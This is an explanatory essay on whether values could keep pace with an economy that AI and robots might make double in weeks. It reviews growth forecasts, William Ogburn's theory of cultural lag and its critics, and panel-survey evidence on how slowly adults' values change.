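# Cultural lag when the economy's doubling time shrinks from centuries to weeks

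## How fast has the economy doubled, and how fast might it double with AI?

Cultural lag is the delay between a change in material conditions, such as a new technology or a faster-growing economy, and the change in values, customs or laws that fits it. The term comes from the sociologist William Ogburn. How much the delay matters depends on how fast conditions change. Economists estimate that in the farming era world output grew by about 5 per cent over a sixty-year life, so people died in nearly the same economy they were born into. At today's pace, output grows about sixfold over the same span. In some forecasts, artificial intelligence (AI) and robots double output many times within one childhood. It is unclear whether values could catch up with an economy changing that fast.

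Culture here means whatever people learn from one another rather than inherit through their genes, such as beliefs, skills, customs and norms. Values are people's shared views of what is good, what they owe each other and what is worth wanting. Institutions are the lasting rules and organisations through which people act together, such as marriage, courts, schools and firms. Values fit when the people and institutions that hold them do well under current conditions, and mismatch is the absence of fit. Values can fit without being morally good, since even a cruel rule can fit its time. Values are in equilibrium when they fit conditions and no longer change because of a gap between the two, though they may still change for other reasons, as fashions do.

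The doubling time is how long total economic output takes to double. At steady growth of r per cent a year, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + r/100) years. For small rates this is close to 70 divided by r, so output doubles in about 35 years at 2 per cent growth and 20 years at 3.5 per cent. The approximation fails at high rates, such as 100 per cent, where it gives 0.7 years instead of one.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Output after an 18-year childhood |
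|---|---|---|
| 0.076% (farming, on one estimate) | 909 years | 1.01 times the start |
| 3.1% (the world in 2026) | 23 years | 1.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 110 times |
| 100% | 1 year | about 260,000 times |

The bottom row is arithmetic, not a forecast, since physical limits might end such growth long before the child grew up.

### History as a sequence of growth modes

The best-known argument that the economy could double in weeks comes from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to two million years of world output. He proposed that history consists of a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate, separated by jumps to much faster rates. Hanson revised the paper several times in 2000, and the fitted numbers below come from the May 2000 version.

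Nobody recorded world output for most of that time, so Hanson relied on a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated from population. Before industry, nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, and gains in productive ability led to more people rather than higher incomes, so population roughly tracks output. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a later study of a similar series for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, multiplies 4 million people in 10,000 BC by 400 dollars each to get a world economy of 1.6 billion dollars. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two population figures from genetic research, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The whole series has 54 data points.

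He tried two ways of joining the modes. In the simpler one, each mode is an exponential curve and total output is their sum. He prefers a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the outputs of the slower and faster modes and a sets how abruptly the faster one takes over. Setting a to 1 gives the simple sum, larger values make the transition sharper, and values near zero make it long and gradual.

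The CES fit gives doubling times of about 224,000 years for foragers, 909 years for farmers and 6.3 years for industry. Farming displaced foraging quickly, around 4900 BC (a = 2.4), as one might expect when two ways of life compete for the same land. Industry took over much more gradually (a = 0.094), and in this fit it outweighs farming only from 2020. The plain sum gives similar figures for foragers and farmers but 15 years for industry, and it needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time that Hanson finds hard to interpret. The average errors of the two fits are almost the same, at 1.7 and 1.8 per cent, so the data give little reason to prefer an industrial doubling time of 6 years to one of 15.

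Hanson then supposed that a new growth mode would speed up growth about as much as earlier ones had. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 246 from foraging to farming, and by about 144 from farming to industry. For a third ratio, he used the size of the largest animal brains before humans, which doubled roughly every 34 million years, 152 times more slowly than the foragers' economy. Dividing 6.3 years by these three ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks. The plain sum gives a far wider range, from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to four years. Hanson wrote of a doubling time in weeks in the May abstract, but by December 2000 he had changed this to "days, not years".

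Hanson called the CES result "remarkably precise", but the precision comes from three ratios that happen to lie close together. One compares brain size with economic output, which he concedes are not directly comparable. The forager figure relies heavily on the two genetic estimates. Much of the rest relies on ancient population figures whose compilers, in a passage Roodman quotes, say they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky accepts the extrapolation as a best guess but grants that there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern.

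Events since 2000 allow a rough test. When two modes are equal in size, the CES formula makes total growth the average of their two rates. For 2020 that gives about 5.5 per cent a year, a doubling time of twelve or thirteen years, which would then fall towards 6.3 years. On Roodman's figures, world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, and growth has not picked up since. Hanson had earlier refitted the CES model to data that stopped in 1900. The refitted model put the transition in 2060 and so underpredicted twentieth-century growth (a factor of 22 rather than the actual 37). He concluded that such models are less reliable about the timing of a transition than about its speed. The six-year figure could therefore still be right if the transition is late, but it could also be wrong.

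Correcting industry's doubling time from 6.3 years to 20 changes the forecast less than one might expect. Once the ratio between farming and industry is recomputed, the same procedure yields a next doubling time of 4 to 23 weeks. However, the procedure cannot explain why another growth mode should come.

Roodman's own work shows how much depends on the choice of curve. He dropped the separate modes and fitted a single process in which a bigger economy grows faster. The curve fits the past twelve thousand years closely, but it predicts infinite output around 2047, which is impossible. It also misses in the two periods that matter here, predicting far too little output for the nineteenth century from earlier data and too much since 1990. Other economists doubt that exponential curves suit even the modern period. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity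 (output from given amounts of labour and capital) rises by steps of roughly constant size, not by a constant percentage. If they are right, percentage productivity growth should tend to fall as the economy gets richer, unless something new intervenes.

### Labour that factories could build

The economic case for very fast growth, which doesn't depend on these curves, is that AI and robots could remove the limit that the supply of workers puts on growth. A firm can always buy more machines, but each extra machine adds less output if the number of workers stays the same, and factories can't make workers. If AI and robots could do the work, factories would produce labour too. In the simplest model, output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and the growth rate is sA − d, where s is the share of output reinvested, A is the yearly output per unit of machinery, and d is the fraction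 of machinery that wears out each year. With s at 0.8, A at 1 and d at 0.1, the economy grows 70 per cent a year until land, ores or energy run short.

Tom Davidson's 2021 *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. On his account, growth sped up for ten thousand years because ideas raised output, output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth took thousands of years to climb from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, and only a few hundred to climb from 0.3 to 3. This feedback loop stopped around 1880, as people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI systems could restart it by doing the work that additional people would have done. Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Most professional opinion was against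 him. In the survey he cites, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that growth per head would average under 5 per cent a year to 2100, though nobody had prompted them to consider AI.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed the theoretical models and found that automating production is enough by itself to raise growth dramatically, because machines can then make machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The argument therefore depends on robots at least as much as on software.

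The most concrete estimate of how fast the economy might grow with AI comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he considers what would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He starts with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He adds data on the equipment each industry holds and replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. He then calculates what he calls the von Neumann growth rate in his technical post *The AI Industrial Explosion*. This is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces.

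The estimated doubling time for an economy run by machines is about a year, using the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions. Construction delays lengthen this, but it stays well under two years. If people consume half of what the machines make, the doubling time is 20 months. It would presumably be longer still if they also gave up fossil fuels, since doing so brings the doubling time closer to two years than one even when all output is reinvested. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the doubling time, because they make up a small part of total output. A robot that costs 30,000 dollars and works around the clock in place of labour at 30 dollars an hour earns back its price in a thousand hours, or six weeks.

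Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because today's factories make few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Electricity generation, for instance, would double in about four years and again in another two. He measures physical output rather than gross domestic product (GDP) because he thinks prices would fall too far for GDP to mean much. His figure is the best supported of the fast estimates, since it uses existing production methods. But it depends entirely on AGI, and Binder says current systems are not close to that.

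Shortening the doubling time from a year to months or weeks requires assuming better technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, looks at the return on buying robots and concludes that a doubling time for the robot population "measured in months could well be on the table". It treats this as a soft lower bound on speed, because it lets the robots finance only themselves. The paper also cites faster doubling in biology: duckweed doubles its mass in under 48 hours, and one species of bacterium doubles in under ten minutes. These examples prove that matter can copy itself at such speeds, but they are weak evidence about steelworks, which, unlike the fruit flies the paper mentions, need planning permission. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly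 doubling and divide the build-up into three phases: human workers under AI direction, then robots that build robots, then manufacturing with atomic precision. Nobody has yet achieved the second or third phase.

An AI growth mode, meaning a period when AI and robots do most work and output doubles within months or weeks, is an extreme case even among fast forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several forecasts, including a scenario from Korinek and Suh in which growth settles at 18 per cent a year once machines can do everything, doubling output about every four years. The highest forecast it lists, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is growth of 30 per cent a year or more, possibly with several doublings within a year.

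### Weak links

Most sceptical economists accept that full automation would speed up growth but doubt that it will happen soon. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026), a growth economist at Stanford, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Although computers invert matrices very quickly, a person still has to decide which ones to invert.

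Suppose an economy's output is the harmonic mean of what its tasks contribute, so that an abundance of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Making half of all tasks free and instantaneous would then double output, and doing the same for 95 per cent of tasks would raise it twentyfold. In both cases, output would then stop growing.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the idea with US data. In their account, past growth came largely from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster. Projected forward, the same process accelerates growth, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They marked the version with these figures as very preliminary and said its weakest part was the use of ChatGPT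 to estimate how fast tasks become automated. According to a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the paper's fastest scenario, which uses different assumptions, has growth reaching 13 per cent a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in under six years. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

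Binder answers the weak-links argument with nearly the same arithmetic. If people must still do one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. That is a little over four doublings, or about four years at one doubling a year, and he expects engineers to automate the remaining task in that time. He adds that babysitters and lawyers are irrelevant to how fast factories can multiply. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to count. An economy could double its steel, housing and weapons every year while GDP, which gives more and more weight to whatever stays scarce, rose much more slowly.

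A harder question is how long it would take to automate the last physical tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an example in which computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year and a physical task needs far more of it than a cognitive task. Machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. The numbers are illustrative, and progress in robot control could greatly shorten the gap, but the example shows how an economy might have a form of AGI for most of a century without an industrial explosion.

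Daron Acemoglu's estimate is lower than any of these. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that he expects AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 per cent, because many tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success from which a machine could learn. Binder objects that what appears to be the same analysis essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. That is a fair objection to a forecast of the coming decade, but it leaves open how quickly firms will adopt newer systems.

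World growth looks ordinary for now. The International Monetary Fund expects output to grow 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, after 3.5 per cent in 2025 (*IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, The Korea Times, 2026). At those rates, the economy doubles every 20 to 23 years. The Fund's economists credit AI with a boom in investment and trade that offsets some of the damage from high oil prices, but they see no acceleration in overall growth. This counts against Hanson's six-year industrial mode, which should have begun to show by now. It is little evidence for or against Binder's estimate, which concerns an economy that can run without human workers, because no country has one.

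## What is cultural lag, and how was it first measured?

How much a faster economy would unsettle people's values depends on how long values take to adjust to new conditions. William Ogburn, then a professor at Columbia University, tried to measure this delay in years. *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (Ogburn, 1922) starts from the idea that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. When industry changes, for example, children need different schooling, and schools may take years to provide it. Ogburn called the mismatch in the meantime "maladjustment".

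In Ogburn's scheme, material culture is the things people make and use, such as houses, factories, machines and manufactured goods. Adaptive culture is the customs, beliefs, laws and institutions by which people adjust to material conditions. Art belongs to neither, since it can change while the machines stay the same, and the family is only partly adaptive, because it gives people affection as well as a living. Ogburn drew his hypothesis as two lines, one for material conditions and one for the custom that suits them. The first line changes at point a and the second at a later point b, and the lag is the time between them.

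He allowed that people could in principle prepare a new law before the machines that require it arrive, but he thought this would take a very high degree of planning and prediction. He also thought most customs fit their conditions partly, rather than perfectly or not at all. In a separate part of the book, he asked whether modern life suits human nature, which he thought had probably changed little since the last ice age. New laws might not fix this different kind of mismatch.

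Ogburn set out what an investigator must do to show that a lag exists:

1. Describe the old material conditions and the old custom, and show how well they fitted.
2. Describe the new conditions and the new custom, and show how well these fit.
3. Show that the old custom suits the new conditions worse than it suited the old ones.
4. Show that the old custom also suits the new conditions worse than the new custom does.
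5. Date the change in conditions and the change in custom, and count the years between them.

Comparing an old custom with its own earlier record distinguishes a lag from an ordinary grievance. A law that had always treated workers badly would be unjust, but it would not be lagging, because it had never served them better.

### The test case: accidents at work

Ogburn worked through all these steps only once, for American laws on workmen's compensation. These laws entitle people hurt at work to a payment based on their injury, so they don't have to sue their employers.

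Before machine industry, accidents at work were few. An injured worker could sue for negligence under the common law, which made the person at fault pay. Ogburn thought this worked tolerably well when tools were simple. Employers began to win cases with new defences in 1837 in England and in 1841 in the United States. An employer owed nothing if the accident was an ordinary risk of the job, if the worker had been careless, or if a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the injury. Meanwhile, accidents multiplied. A government statistician estimated that by 1917 industrial accidents in the United States were killing about 28,000 people a year and disabling another 875,000 for four weeks or longer.

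Several states softened the old law before they replaced it, so Ogburn also had to show that these amendments had not solved the problem. In a New York sample of 902 temporarily disabled workers, 397 received nothing and another 304 recovered less than half of what the injury had cost them. Under compensation laws, injured workers received payment almost automatically, and employers had a reason to prevent accidents. In one group of iron and steel plants, the accident rate fell by about half after 1912, though Ogburn granted that the laws were not the only cause.

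Ogburn could easily date the end of the lag to about 1915, when 22 of the 48 states had compensation laws in force. By the end of that year, Pennsylvania and Delaware were the only highly industrial states without such a law.

The start of the lag was harder to date because nobody had counted accidents in the early factories, so Ogburn estimated them. In 1870, about 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. He assumed that they died at the rate he had worked out for such men in 1913, about one per thousand a year, which gives 3,500 deaths. Later records showed about 30 long disabilities and 100 short ones for every death, so he estimated about 100,000 long disabilities and 350,000 short ones for 1870. He thought that even half as many accidents would have justified a compensation law. In 1840, however, the country had little heavy industry and fewer than 3,000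 miles of railway, compared with about 53,000 in 1870. He therefore dated the change in conditions to between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century.

No state had a compensation law in force before 1910, near the end of that half-century, and courts struck down early attempts in Maryland, Montana and New York. Five states had working laws at the start of 1912, and 42 had them by 1921. Apart from piecemeal amendments to the old law, American practice stayed the same for at least forty years and then changed almost everywhere within about ten.

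The delay also differed between countries that used much the same machines. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and Britain, France, Italy and others followed in the 1890s. Even Russia and Bulgaria, which had far less industry than the United States, had such laws by 1910. The fifty-year lag therefore depended at least partly on what courts and legislatures did, not only on steam engines and railways. Ogburn recognized part of this, noting that Germany had a working plan in 1884, so Americans were not waiting for somebody to invent one. But he did not estimate when Germany first needed such a law, so his data can't be used to compare the German lag with the American one.

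### Forests, taxes and hilltop villages

Ogburn only sketched his other cases, the fullest of which concerns American forests. Early settlers had more trees than they wanted and needed farmland, so clearing or even burning the trees made sense. As the population and industry grew, the same habit led to timber shortages, soil erosion and floods. Ogburn thought a conservation policy should have begun around 1875, but he found no serious sign of one before 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century. He admitted that both dates were uncertain, because some measures would have made sense early in the nineteenth century and many private owners were still cutting in the old way when he wrote.

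He also listed the general property tax, which suited a country of farms because an assessor could see nearly everything a farmer owned. Once much of people's wealth consisted of stocks and bonds, they could hide it. In 1866, assessors in Cincinnati valued personal property at slightly more than land and buildings. By 1892 the assessed value of land and buildings had more than doubled, while that of personal property had fallen by a third, though the city's people surely did not own less of it. Ogburn put no figure on this lag. He thought the family had been equally slow to adjust to factory work.

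In one of his cases, material conditions changed because raiding ended, rather than because of a new machine. The Hopi people of Arizona built their villages on top of steep mesas, probably for defence against raiders. The raids stopped in the 1860s, but about fifty years later most families still lived several hundred feet above their springs, and women carried the water up every day.

Ogburn gave lengths for three lags, ranging from 25 to 50 years, or roughly one to two generations. He chose these examples to illustrate a hypothesis, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical lag lasts or how often customs adjust without much delay.

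### Why customs follow late

Sometimes people have not yet thought of the custom they need. American cities grew much larger while their governments still followed the models of small towns, and for a long time hardly anyone proposed anything better. More often, Ogburn thought, the new arrangement exists but spreads slowly. Most state legislatures met only once every two years, which by itself delayed new laws. The managers of one subway tried to make passengers enter by the end doors and leave by the centre doors, but gave up partly because so many people would have had to change a habit.

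Groups within a society also want different things. Injured workers needed compensation laws, but legislatures that represented everyone had to pass them. Ogburn suspected that these laws would have come sooner in a society made up entirely of people at risk of injury. Many other reforms cost wealthy people money and brought them no obvious benefit.

Adjustment also takes longer when technology affects an institution less directly. A company reorganises soon after its technology changes, while a city government, which deals with the results only indirectly, takes longer. A general philosophy such as laissez-faire, the belief that governments should leave business alone, takes longer still. A custom may also lag because it depends partly on something that has not changed. In Ogburn's example, the position of women depended on industry but also on marriage and the care of children, which had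 changed much less and so slowed the adjustment to changes in industry.

Finally, people come to regard some customs as right in themselves and put pressure on anyone who departs from them. Ogburn gave monogamy and the American Constitution as examples. This reason bears most directly on values. In 1922 he offered it as a plausible cause without trying to measure its strength, and later researchers have tested it far more closely than he could.

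### Lags that pile up

Ogburn expected lags to become more common because he believed that invention speeds up as inventions accumulate. New inventions mostly combine older ones, so the more inventions exist, the more combinations are possible. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), a history of Ogburn's work on technology, recounts that he compared this process to compound interest. Religion and the family do not seem to accumulate in this way. Machines should therefore change faster and faster, while many of the customs around them do not.

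For the same reason, he thought of lag as a problem of modern times. In earlier ages, material conditions seldom changed fast enough to leave customs behind. He allowed for exceptions, such as the ancient Hebrews, who according to the Old Testament found it hard to give up nomadic customs after they took up farming.

If inventions kept coming faster, he wrote, unfinished adjustments would pile up. Eventually there might be so many that people would make many of them at once, and "revolution" would probably be the right word for that. He called this "thinkable" rather than likely, and added that other factors might limit the process.

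The forecast depends on how often new adjustments arise and how long each one takes. Multiplying the rate by the duration gives the number under way at any time. If a society needs one major reform every five years and each takes fifty years, ten are unfinished at any moment. If the need for a new one arises every six months, the backlog grows to a hundred, unless reforms also become quicker. Ogburn had no evidence on whether lags were getting longer or shorter, because he had measured only one of them with care.

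Ogburn's framework does not require the backlog to grow without limit. Duncan (1959), in *An Appreciation of William Fielding Ogburn*, explained that maladjustment prompts efforts to restore a balance. But while technology keeps changing, new lags appear as people remove old ones. On this account, a society could manage every change well and still never have customs that fit its technology.

Ogburn advised shortening the lags. From 1930 to 1933, he directed research for President Herbert Hoover's committee on social trends. Godin reports that the committee recommended slowing changes that came too fast as well as speeding up those that lagged. Ogburn and his colleague Colum Gilfillan also estimated that an invention typically took 33 years to go from its origin to being ready for sale. In 1937, Ogburn argued that the interval before an invention came into full use left society time to study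 it and plan, but this holds only as long as the interval stays long.

### Forerunners and critics

Thorstein Veblen, an American economist of an earlier generation, had already written that institutions change in response to science and technology, and at different rates. He argued that some classes encounter new technology in their daily work and others hardly at all, so their habits of thought drift apart. This adds to Ogburn's two lines the possibility that one society can contain several lags at once. *The Theory of Cultural Lag*, an article comparing the two men, calls their theories essentially identical. Ogburn denied borrowing from Veblen. According to Brinkman and Brinkman in *Cultural Lag*, he said he had never read Veblen on the point and named Karl Marx as his starting point.

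Sociologists took up the concept quickly and soon began to criticise it. Godin lists critical papers from Woodard in 1934 to Carr and Stermer in 1952. The most damaging problem concerns the start of a lag. Anyone can look up when a state passed a law, but deciding when the state *needed* it involves a judgement about what people should have done. The result for workmen's compensation depends heavily on that judgement:

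| Possible start of the American lag | Date | Years until 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| First American case on the fellow-worker defence | 1841 | 74 |
| Ogburn's estimate | 1850–70 | 45–65 |
| Germany's compensation plan | 1884 | 31 |

Ogburn believed that industry could have afforded compensation from the beginning, which favours an early date. Someone who thinks a country cannot be late in adopting a law that nobody has devised would choose 1884. Accident statistics cannot show which date is right. Ogburn partly conceded this in 1922, when he wrote that an existing custom will appear to lag as soon as people think of a better one. He added that a proposal for reform does not prove a lag, since many reforms would do no good.

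He also mixed two kinds of evidence, arguing that compensation was fairer to workers and that it reduced accidents and paid injured people sooner. The fall in accidents and the faster payments are evidence of whether the law fitted industrial conditions, but fairness is a separate, moral question. Briggle and Mitcham similarly argue in their encyclopedia entry, *Cultural Lag*, that "catching up" with technology is not a technical task, because it involves a series of decisions about the good life and the ideal society.

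Osborne goes further in her master's thesis, *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*. She objects that Ogburn assumed that the parts of a culture fit together and that change leads towards improvement, and she concludes that his hypothesis can't be measured or falsified. Her criticism is fair for his starting dates but too sweeping for the rest of his work. Public records show how compensation laws spread from state to state, and that most of the United States adopted them about thirty years after Germany. Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by measuring how long one place takes to follow another, but they still have to explain why the leader's custom is the one that fits.

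Other critics accused Ogburn of technological determinism, the belief that technology dictates how people live. Some of his statements fit that description, such as his 1938 remark that "what you do is likely to be determined by technology". But he had already acknowledged in 1922 that causes can run the other way, as when a religion forbids certain foods or inspires a new kind of building. Godin notes that from the mid-1940s Ogburn put more emphasis on causes other than technology and on people's freedom to choose. In his 1957 essay *Cultural Lag as Theory*, quoted by Brinkman and Brinkman, he wrote that the part of culture that changes first "may be technological, economic, ideological, or anything else".

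The sociologist C. Wright Mills suggested that technology itself may be what lags, because powerful companies use patents and other means to hold it back.

Ogburn's broader definition answers the charge of determinism, but it rules out very little, because any part of culture can lead and any other can follow. Brinkman and Brinkman quote a critic who complained that talk of lags can be made to agree with "virtually any configuration" of facts. Ogburn's narrower claim of 1922 was that, in modern times, most change begins with material things, and laws and customs follow. This claim is more useful because evidence could count against it, and it is the one that matters if machines are speeding up the economy.

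The concept was nevertheless popular from the 1920s through the 1950s. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a 1988 thesis by Stephen Alter, attributes this to the way talk of lags let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing only to measure something. The idea became less popular as faith in social progress declined, apart from a short revival when atomic power arrived. Osborne complains that introductory textbooks still teach it after a century of criticism.

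One of the earliest objections concerned what a lag consists of. The social psychologist Floyd Allport (1924) reviewed the book soon after it came out. In *Social Change*, he protested that Ogburn wrote about culture as though it acted by itself. Allport argued that people act and culture is the result, so a law of cultural growth that leaves out the behaviour of individuals describes change without explaining it. He also pointed out that Ogburn contradicted himself, writing on one page that culture grows "because of purely cultural factors" and two pages later that man is the active agent in every social change.

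Allport still called Ogburn's treatment of lag brilliant and convincing, and he thought Ogburn might accept a restatement of the theory in terms of habit. Allport attributed lag to people's established habits getting in the way of new ones, rather than to a conflict between two parts of a culture, as Ogburn had. This changes the explanation for the half-century lag but not its dates or length. On Allport's account, the length of a lag depends on how readily people give up what they have learned and on what each generation teaches the next.

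## Why do values change more slowly than technology?

Allport thought that lags came from habits people find hard to give up. Researchers can now check part of this idea, because they have asked the public the same questions for half a century, sometimes re-interviewing the same people. A firm can replace a machine as soon as a better one would pay for itself. Values take longer to change, for at least three reasons. People form most of their values when young and then keep them. They copy their elders because it saves effort, and they hesitate to break a norm while they expect everyone else to follow it. A faster economy would affect each of these differently, so it matters which of them limits how fast values change.

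### Waiting for the next generation

In 1972, 42 per cent of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books, but by 2019 a quarter did. Hardly any of this fall came from people changing their minds, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* (2019). In 1972, 55 per cent of people born before 1928 supported a ban, compared with 25 per cent of people aged 26 or younger. Opinion within each group was almost the same 47 years later, and the national average fell because the older people had died.

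A society's average values change as older people die and younger people with different values take their place, a process sociologists call cohort replacement. Its speed depends on how long people live and how much values differ between generations. Suppose that adult life lasts sixty years and that there are equal numbers of adults at every age. Each year, one adult in sixty dies and a new adult replaces them. Even if every new adult held a new value, it would take thirty years to reach half of all adults through replacement alone. Generations rarely differ that much. If new adults are 30 percentage points more likely to hold a value than the people they replace, the share of adults who hold it rises by half a point a year, regardless of how fast the economy grows. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, calls the process inherently slow because it has to wait for older people to die.

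Most surveys question new people each time, so they can't show directly whether individuals change their minds. That requires a panel, a survey that questions the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used panels from the General Social Survey, the American survey behind the library figures. Interviewers spoke to each person three times between 2006 and 2014, about two years apart. The 183 questions covered politics, race, gender, religion and habits such as going to bars.

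If people update their views, a change between the first and second interviews should last into the third. If their views are settled, a changed answer is only a mistake or a passing mood, and the third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted each person's third answer from a weighted average of the first two, and estimated the weight on the second, φ, from the data. A φ of 0.5 means that both earlier answers predict the third equally well, as they would if views were settled, while a φ of 1 means that the second answer has completely replaced the first. For most questions, φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

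One of their examples shows how little lasting change this implies. The survey asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer at the second interview. If only chance were involved, about 129 of them would have given the new answer again at the third. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. This question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

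About 40 per cent of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. On most of the rest, fewer than 1 per cent of people had changed for good, and the figure never exceeded 5 per cent. Where lasting change differed clearly by age, it was usually greater among people under 30. On a few questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people under 30 showed any. Changes in behaviour lasted better than changes in opinion. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect to see them again, but nobody notices if a person becomes slightly more liberal.

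Kiley and Vaisey's calculation removes changes in the overall average, so if some event had moved everyone's views by the same amount in the same direction, they would not have counted it as updating. This matters for cultural lag because a general response to a changing economy might look exactly like that. Vaisey and Kiley partly addressed this limitation in a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. Settled views explained the answers better in 71 per cent of these, updating did in 16 per cent, and the rest were unclear. They also tried a much stricter model in which neither individuals nor the average changed, and it still fitted 83 per cent of the cases acceptably. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel: reading a newspaper,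 going to a bar and keeping a gun at home.

But each of these panels lasted only four years, and a value that moves half a point a year would shift by just two points in that time. Longer panels show more change. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years and found that 297 of 428 questions fitted a model in which each person drifts steadily in some direction. But the drift was small. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, put it at an average of 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that rate, a person who kept drifting the same way for fifty years would move about a third of a standard deviation, much less than the typical difference between two people.

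Edelmann and colleagues thought that researchers should measure how much adults change rather than keep arguing over whether they do. They took 609 questions from seven panel surveys in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. After setting aside random fluctuation, they divided the variation in answers into lasting differences between people and changes within people over the course of the panel. Change within people made up 9.4 per cent of this variation for the median question and 26 per cent at most. It was lowest for religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties, which are among the values that might most need to change under a new way of life. It was higher for questions about things that had themselves changed, such as confidence in particular leaders. In the American General Social Survey, people with a college degree changed less than those without one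 on over 80 per cent of the questions.

These results are strong evidence that adults rarely change their values much over a few years, but weaker evidence that childhood fixes values for good. The lasting differences between people reflect everything that happened to them before the first interview, and someone who joins a panel at 50 has already had three decades of adult life. The surveys also come from rich countries in fairly ordinary times, when few people had a pressing reason to reconsider how they lived.

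### When adults do change their minds

Attitudes to gay people are the clearest exception. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, adults updated their views on all six questions about gay rights. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) tracked the share of Americans who thought sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all". That share rose only from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 13.6 per cent in 1990, then reached 58.3 per cent by 2018.

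Kranjac and Wagmiller used regression to separate the effect of people's birth year from the effect of the survey year. This gave them one estimate of the change due to cohort replacement and another of the change within cohorts. Dividing by the length of each period gives the yearly rates:

| Period | Cohort replacement, points a year | Change within cohorts, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
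| 1991–2002 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +0.5 | +1.3 |

Generational replacement raised acceptance throughout the period, by no more than about half a point a year. Until 1991, people already in the population were becoming less accepting, which cancelled this effect. They then became more accepting, and their change of mind accounted for nearly four-fifths of the rise after 2002. The split is approximate because people also age between surveys, and this kind of regression can't fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey date.

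*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (2021) reports that support for same-sex marriage among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 47 per cent in 2006 to 71 per cent in 2014. About half of the 2014 group had been too young for the survey in 2006. If support among the other half had stayed at 47 per cent, about 95 per cent of the newcomers would have had to be in favour to produce the rise. Many of those who were already adults in 2006 must therefore have changed their minds, unless they had already been far more supportive than the rest of their age group.

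It is less clear why they did so. Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest three causes: campaigners came to present the issue as one of civil rights rather than religion, many more people knew someone who was openly gay, and some states legalized same-sex marriage. They don't claim to have separated these causes. Even the link with personal contact, which appears in many surveys, is hard to interpret, because gay people may be more likely to come out to friends who already accept them.

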